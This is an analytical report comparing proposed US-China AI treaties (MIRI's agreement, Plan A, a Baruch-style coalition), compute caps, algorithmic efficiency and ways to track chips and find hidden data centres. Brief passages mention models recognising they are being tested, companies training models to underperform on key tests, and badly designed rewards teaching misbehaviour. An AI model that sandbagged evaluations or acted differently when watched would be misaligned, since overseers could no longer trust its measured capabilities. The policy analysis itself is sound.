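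The two governments first declare their computing sites and stop all new training. After long negotiations, the existing companies resume training under "total research transparency", publishing their algorithms and letting outsiders see how they train their models, but keeping the weights secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes how hardware is controlled. Chip factories may sell only to licensed customers, auditors from both countries watch the factories, and all the chips go to data centres that each side can inspect. This resembles the "dominion" over uranium that Baruch wanted, except that two rival governments share control. Both then raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. Other countries become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and, in return for following the rules, get data centres, access to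 the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

Under the plan, governments would use transparency to learn what they should ban. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts it as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". In the scenario, a training practice becomes off limits if most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this deal is incomplete, because the United States and China could each wreck the other's computing but would have no rules for settling a dispute first. Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Such rules may also be hard to agree on, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. A co-author of the scenario replied that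 the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt something better, but that even a "relatively structureless" deal would be a significant improvement on having none.

Kokotajlo compares the deal to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when staff from the two countries coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to run the deal day by day. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and within a year of victory they were deadlocked over atomic energy. The two governments could also deadlock under MIRI's agreement, but a training run that needs approval would then stay forbidden. A government considering Plan A would have to sign without knowing what would happen in a deadlock.

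The critic also asks who would enforce the promises made to everyone else. Plan A offers privacy for some conversations with AI, but neither government would lose its data centres for breaking that promise. Another LessWrong user argues more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan in which the governments in charge keep it, and that they would have every reason to prefer the second plan.

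Plan A is designed so that countries would lose data centres if the deal collapsed. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy them first. The 1946 plan also distributed its plants among countries in case it collapsed, but would have left them intact for the host countries to seize.

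### The coalition that took Baruch's name

The activist Rufo Guerreschi convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, he called for non-governmental organisations, and then states, to found a "global federal" organisation that would manage AI's risks and opportunities for everyone. A first group of states would call a constituent assembly to write a charter, as the American states did in the 1780s, without having to wait for every country to agree.

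By early 2026 the Coalition had changed its strategy. Guerreschi now argued that a treaty among a hundred nations would be worthless without the United States and China, and that everything depended on Presidents Trump and Xi. The Coalition, which had ten member organisations and had received $60,000, set out to persuade about a dozen people who might influence Trump to support a "Deal of the Century". This deal needs the two states least likely to accept outside control, whereas an assembly could have started with any willing states. Guerreschi also says that a treaty is worth having only if it reduces the global concentration of power and wealth, but one written by two governments could easily increase it.

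The Coalition has campaigned for a treaty more than it has drafted one, so its entries in this comparison are mostly aims.

| | 1946 plan | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Coalition for a Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership or licensing** | Authority owns or manages dangerous work and licenses the rest | Chips stay with their owners; large training runs banned, medium ones licensed | Companies keep building AI; two governments control chip supply | Strong global organisation at first; now whatever the two powers agree |
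| **Inspection** | By the authority | By the United States and China, with a technical body coordinating | Mutual, with published research | Left to negotiators |
| **Veto** | None over punishment | Both leading powers, over rules and challenge inspections | No formal rule; bargaining power decides | Assembly would avoid one; a two-power deal needs both to agree |
| **Order of steps** | Controls first, American disarmament last | Exchange of information, tests of verification, then limits | Declarations and a halt, then supervised progress | Willing states first; later, the two powers first |
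| **Benefits** | Licensed peaceful uses; plants spread among nations | Members keep their chips and today's AI | Access to AI and a share of the wealth | Wider sharing of power and wealth |

MIRI's agreement is mostly Baruch-style, though it does not use the name. It provides for licences, prohibitions and inspections, and members cannot veto punishment. A member with credible evidence could act against a violator on its own, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Plan A takes little from Baruch except control of the raw material, and is closer to the missile treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Guerreschi's federal organisation was as ambitious as Baruch's plan. The two-power deal is still named after Baruch, but it would be Baruch-style only if Trump and Xi chose to create an authority with real powers.

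### Whether the authority should build AI itself

None of these plans begins by giving an authority a monopoly on the dangerous work, which the consultants of 1946 thought essential. The nearest equivalent is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the proposal, under which MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

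The consultants' main reasons apply fairly well to AI. People who build the technology would make better inspectors than police would, and no country would have a national project for its neighbours to fear. A shared project would also give countries a reason to keep participating.

Some joint projects would not remove the rivalry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international inspection agency, a pact against the spread of advanced chips, and a public-private AI project for the United States and its allies. The allies might trust each other enough to share a laboratory, but China would still be a competitor. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies should pool their computing and talent to build competitive frontier models of their own. That might spread power more widely, but it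 would also add another competitor.

Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to building advanced AI jointly, which is that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. Kokotajlo objects to monopoly because whoever controlled the only advanced AI could use it to take power at home as well as abroad. A body that both built AI and judged its safety would also have an interest in approving its own work. And since model weights are easy to copy, a member could leave a shared laboratory with a copy of everything the others had paid for, whereas a state that left the Authority proposed in 1946 could have seized only the plants on its own soil.

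A body that only licenses and forbids avoids most of this, but it may lose touch with the technology. To address this, MIRI proposes that the Technical Body test medium-sized models trained by others and adjust the limits if the models are more capable than expected. Under Plan A, the companies publish their research and remain privately owned. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought private ownership was unrealistic, arguing that a government worried enough about superintelligence to make a deal with China would not leave the technology to private companies.

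The deeper disagreement is about how long a ban can last. Plan A says that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after about thirty years. A longer halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed. Plan A would therefore use the halt to build AI at about the level of top human experts, keep it in guarded data centres and have it work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI to solve alignment, because early systems might not be able to do it, or might not be trying to.

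Each side accepts part of the other's case. Plan A begins with a halt to training, and MIRI lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its ban. Plan A says people should prefer a longer halt if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety. Kokotajlo also concedes that a decade of growth could leave the world with ten or a hundred times as much computing power if the deal failed, which is why the plan depends on destroying the new data centres.

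For the United States and China, a body that forbids and inspects AI development seems easier to create first than one that builds a shared AI, because they would not have to agree on what the AI should value or who would control it. Resuming development might be harder, because under MIRI's agreement either government could keep the ban in place for as long as it liked, even after the danger had passed, if it thought the other would gain more from lifting it.

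## Where the limit is set, and whether it holds

Most plans for limiting AI restrict work by how much computation it takes. They set a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, either a ban or only a duty to report. Governments would rather ban dangerous models directly, but developers often cannot tell how capable a model will be until they have trained it. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, and an inspector can check that figure from the number of chips and how long they run.

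In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either link can fail. A narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot, and Aguirre would probably regulate the narrow model more strictly. The link between computation and capability is the bigger problem for a treaty because it changes every year.

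### Total computation and speed

A cap on total FLOP limits the size of a training run, however long it takes, while a cap on a cluster's FLOP per second limits how quickly anyone can finish a run. For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has a theoretical speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and in practice would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If no cluster were faster, a government that broke the agreement would need most of a year to train such a model, and its rivals would have that long to notice. But a speed cap would not stop a developer from training a larger model by running the same cluster for five years.

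A cap on total computation covers a developer who uses fewer chips for longer, but it is harder to check. Inspectors can count chips in one visit, but to check the total they must know what the chips did over many months.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, of which four give numbers:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training overseen above | Speed banned above | Speed overseen above |
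|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The strictest ban, MIRI's, sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the loosest sets it a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about a month, while 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a hundred thousand of them for nearly ten months. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would rule out repeating some well-known training runs, including those of the Chinese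 model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

MIRI's limits on cluster size and total computation work well together. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic rate would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster too small to need monitoring could not break the ban in any useful time. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit matters more than the limit on total computation, because even at its full theoretical speed, the fastest cluster allowed would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

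Aguirre's speed limit is meant instead to keep a finished AI system from running too fast or on too large a scale. His total also covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, including the computation used to run the model.

### The same ability for less computation

The most serious technical objection to any fixed cap is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assume that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

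C = k ln F + b,

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models from one family share a recipe, so comparing a large one with a small one gives k. Three families of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants last year's capability can therefore let ln F fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about a sixth of the computation.

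At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in about 2.6 years (ln 100/ln 6). Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP because a model trained with more than that would be dangerous. After 2.6 years, a developer could build the same model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cap would have to fall to 10²⁴ to prevent it. MIRI's limit would weaken in the same way. Ten months after someone trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, another developer could match it with less than 10²⁴.

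The sixfold figure is rough, because each of the three Llama families contained only four models. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they got about ninefold when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability. A hundredfold fall in the computation needed takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate that MIRI uses, and 2.1 years at ninefold. Even the slower rate would undermine a fixed cap well before the end of a treaty meant to last for decades. Aguirre concedes this in a footnote, citing a finding that image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year. He says that if this also held for the most capable AI, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

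One good reason to think that small runs are improving more slowly than large ones is that many new methods help large runs most. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the difference with invented numbers: one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer who moves from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP may lose part of the benefit, and the hundredfold fall would then take longer than 2.6 years.

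By contrast, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Some used much less, and backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even without limiting the pace of its own research. If he is right, the 10²⁷ caps in the table might never block a training run.

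### What a cap on training can miss

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, now accounts for a large part of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss. However, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A cap that counted only pretraining would treat the two models almost the same.

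Counting all the training would fix that for new models, but not for models whose weights are already public. Someone could download one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and make it much more capable with a small fraction of that compute. MIRI therefore proposes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. *A Narrow Path* gives no number for this and would instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable.

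Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training a model and using it, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks. A developer could have another company run these tasks as an ordinary customer and send back the graded results. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, blurs the line too. The small model's training may fall well below a cap only because the computation behind the larger model isn't counted. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

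Even a complete count of the computation used in training would not limit what people do with a finished model. They can let it reason for longer or run many copies at once. Aguirre's speed limit is the only limit in the table that addresses this, and it is high. A model that uses a trillion weights takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token, so 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow fifty million tokens per second, enough for a million copies working together at fifty tokens per second each. A limit low enough to prevent a large automated research team would also restrict many ordinary services.

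Speed limits are also weaker because a developer can spread the work over several sites. In conventional training, the chips exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close together on very fast connections. Aguirre relies on this when he suggests building chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. But in low-bandwidth training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, so ordinary long-distance connections may be enough.

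A hundred sites with 15 H100s each, one below MIRI's monitoring threshold, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks, or in about six weeks if the distance between them halved their efficiency. The run would still be illegal because the cap on total FLOP covers all the sites together, but no single site would need to be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training and better hardware to make any given threshold harder to maintain, and warn that the work could move to consumer graphics chips, which they leave out of their analysis. Distance probably reduces efficiency more for the largest models, so this loophole is most useful for fairly small runs, and more runs will be small enough as the compute needed for training falls.

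A cap on single runs also leaves most research unrestricted. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Some of that goes to serving customers, but it also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP together use as much computation as one run of 10²⁶, and none would break any of the bans in the table.

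AI systems now do a growing share of this research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, although overall capability scores had not sped up as much. The sixfold estimate uses data from before this change, so it may now be too low.

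### Lowering the cap

Negotiators could lower the cap as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the cap would have to halve about every four and a half months. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China could each block a cut, so it would be safer to agree on a schedule in advance. But the schedule would depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. If the cap fell sixfold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell ninefold, then after three years developers could legally build a model that would originally have needed 3.4 times the initial cap.

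Each cut to the cap also gives more people the means to break it. A hundred H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine and a half months, while a run of 10²⁶ would need 10,000 for the same period. Koopmanschap and Barten think that under a lower cap inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones from the factory, at a higher cost, but would find it much harder to locate hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. If they are right, enforcement will fail first against anyone who already has undeclared chips as the cap falls.

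Lower thresholds are hard to pass even when they ban nothing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, which weakens that comparison. His worry about small firms still applies, and a treaty that lowered its cap every few months would face the same objection each time.

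### Limiting research

Compute requirements fall because researchers run experiments, many of them on large clusters, so a treaty could try to slow the decline. MIRI's agreement does this through research bans. Plan A instead calls for publishing the algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. backslashN points out that Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on this assumption. If the best methods already work below 10²⁶ FLOP, publishing them helps anyone with a modest hidden cluster. MIRI's approach is less exposed to that risk, but it requires policing ideas, which people can carry in their heads.

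It is unknown how much a research ban would help, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the question as future work. A ban would probably slow progress a lot if research requires large experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A ban would help less if small experiments and clever reasoning are enough, and AI systems that can do research make this more likely.

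Another way to slow research is to ration the computing power it uses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their chips, have auditors verify the figures, and cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI-driven progress, by a year. They see this as time to negotiate something stronger. In the supplements to the full version, they admit that their basic auditing method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

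Rationing requires a definition of research that improves capabilities. A safety experiment may also teach a company how to train a better model, and the company has a strong incentive to classify it as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, but would ignore activities that use little computing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding most of the problem by having companies publish their safety research. Companies would use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would therefore be funding research that its competitors could use for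 free.

Under one option in the same proposal, the only models companies could use for AI research would be those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That would slow progress most when AI is contributing most to it. Auditors would have to read the models' activity and judge whether it counted as AI research. A government might let its own regulator do this, but is much less likely to let a rival's.

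### Measuring the models instead

If computation is a poor guide to capability, a treaty could limit capability itself. Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss moves toward this. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

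A limit on loss would still catch some of the wrong models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. The developer would give up little, because customers do not pay for low loss.

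Kaplan also worries that companies would respond by training smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Among four recent models in Anthropic's automated tests, the larger ones misbehaved less. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

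Tests of the finished model avoid some of these problems, since a company that made its model worse at everything would lose customers. The company could still train the model to do badly only on the tests that mattered. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the same tasks and reviewing the company's research records. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Ho and colleagues tried using benchmark scores to detect a sudden acceleration in simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations where nothing had changed. That might be reliable enough to start an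 inquiry, but two governments suspicious of each other could not use it to trigger penalties.

The AI Futures Project would ideally go further and limit risk directly, for instance by requiring each company to stay below a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk. This would reward a company for safer methods as well as slower progress, but it depends on judgements that nobody can check against experience. The project warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. Disputes over the estimates would be worse between rival states.

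Capability limits work best as a way of setting the compute cap, which is how MIRI would use its tests of medium-sized models. Tests could not replace the cap, because a model has to be at least partly trained before it can be tested, and by then it can be stolen or hidden. A secret project would also not submit its model for testing, so inspectors would have to find its chips to stop it.

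## Finding the chips and inspecting the sites

A government would need chips to train a forbidden model in secret, so inspectors would look for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three problems. Inspectors have to make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and stop the owners of monitored chips from using them to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

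### From the factory to the register

Counting new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. ASML sells the lithography machines and knows which factories bought them. TSMC uses the machines to print processors on silicon wafers. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, a step no other company can do at a comparable scale. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro install the finished chips, and the servers go to data centres, often through distributors.

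Inspectors could compare the records that each of these companies already keeps. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. To hide much production, a government would have to get several firms, in several countries, to falsify their records in matching ways.

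Companies have sometimes tracked chips by hand. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, employees would watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips, so most proposals include a registry of each chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it left the factory. Owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would check the serial numbers in the racks against the registry. Inspectors would also have to watch owners destroy broken chips. Otherwise, if owners wrote off 2 per cent of twenty million chips a year, 400,000 could leave the registry each year without anyone checking that they were broken.

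Koopmanschap and Barten would add a presumption against selling chips to anyone outside the regime, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think this would work today because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. In the worst case, governments could stop all production by closing a handful of plants.

Chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory. Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more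 than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that American officials have hidden trackers in shipments they considered risky. These trackers may catch individual smugglers, but they don't help anyone count the chips in other shipments.

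China's own chip factories are too big to keep secret, but TSMC's records don't cover their output, and only the Chinese government can let inspectors in to count it. As that output grows, the threat of cutting China off from TSMC also weakens. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, partly to keep Chinese firms dependent on American designs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that this policy has slowed China's push to build its own chips and software.

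Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few firms control chip production is ending. The most ambitious controls, which engineers would build into the chips, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, a large share of the world's chips could come from factories that never agreed to include the controls.

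Tighter export controls could postpone that. The MATCH Act, now part of a US defence bill, would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. But it would also give China another reason to make its own, and Beijing has already condemned such measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Unlike a registry that relied on TSMC's cooperation, an agreement that put inspectors from each side in the other's factories would survive the loss of TSMC's near-monopoly.

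### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Regulators could ask the chip itself where it is. In the most promising method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

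d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where light travels at about two thirds of that speed, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. Suppose a smuggler has moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. However good the connection, the chip cannot answer a landmark in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds.

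A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because the reply cannot be sent before the question arrives. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American policy institute IAPS, concludes that timing replies is harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise, and that a software-only version would be fairly cheap. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also prefers timed replies to the alternatives, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expects such a system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

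When inspectors check a chip's location by how quickly it replies, a slow reply may mean the chip is far away or only that the network is busy. An offline chip gives no reply, which is suspicious but also happens when a chip breaks. If someone extracts the chip's private key, a computer left behind at the approved site can answer in the chip's place.

A chip may be in the right place but used by the wrong people. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules against this kind of remote access. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

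The bigger problem for an international agreement is that timed replies locate chips too imprecisely. Moving a chip 50 kilometres adds only about half a millisecond to the round trip through fibre, and ordinary network delays often vary by more than that. Timed replies can therefore show that a chip is still in the country that bought it, which is what an export regulator wants to know, but they can't reliably show that it is still in its registered data centre rather than a secret one in the next town. Chinese-made chips would also not reply to an American landmark server unless the Chinese government agreed to it.

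### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters build security features, such as location checks, into advanced AI chips. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism". That mechanism could be timed replies or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare.

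The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

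On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips, and they expected a House vote within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the three chip laws in the bill. Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so this one will probably pass.

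Nvidia has started checking where its chips are before the law requires it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the company's free Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also promised to keep visiting customers to check that the chips are still there. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips. It could show whether location checks work on a large scale, but China is unlikely to accept evidence from a system that an American company runs for American regulators.

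### How large a site can stay hidden

Chips that left the factory before a registry existed are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

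Epoch worked from public sources. An inspectorate that could demand sales records would probably do better, except with smuggled chips, whose records are likely to be false. Even if inspectors know who owns the chips, they may not know which building the chips are in. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million. A million missing chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each, or ten thousand shipping containers with a hundred in each.

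Whether satellites can find such a site depends mostly on its cooling equipment. The table gives each site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. The last column assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
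| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 5 years |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building stands out. Below about 5 megawatts, cooling towers no longer make economic sense, and the site becomes harder to tell apart from nearby buildings.

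Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. Their main evidence is Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling.

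Electricity records have a similar limit. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount all day. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady demand. To find a 0.1-megawatt site, inspectors would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Ansari notes that nobody has published an error rate for detecting AI training from power use. Inspectors would also need the records, but a government hiding a data centre could tell the power company to withhold them, or could build its own generator.

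A government could make the chips harder to find by putting them underground, or inside a factory that already needs a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult.

The strictest proposed limits apply to much smaller sites than these. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers, while satellites can reliably detect only sites with 10,000 or more. To find sites between those sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, spies and whistleblowers, though small sites have few employees who might talk.

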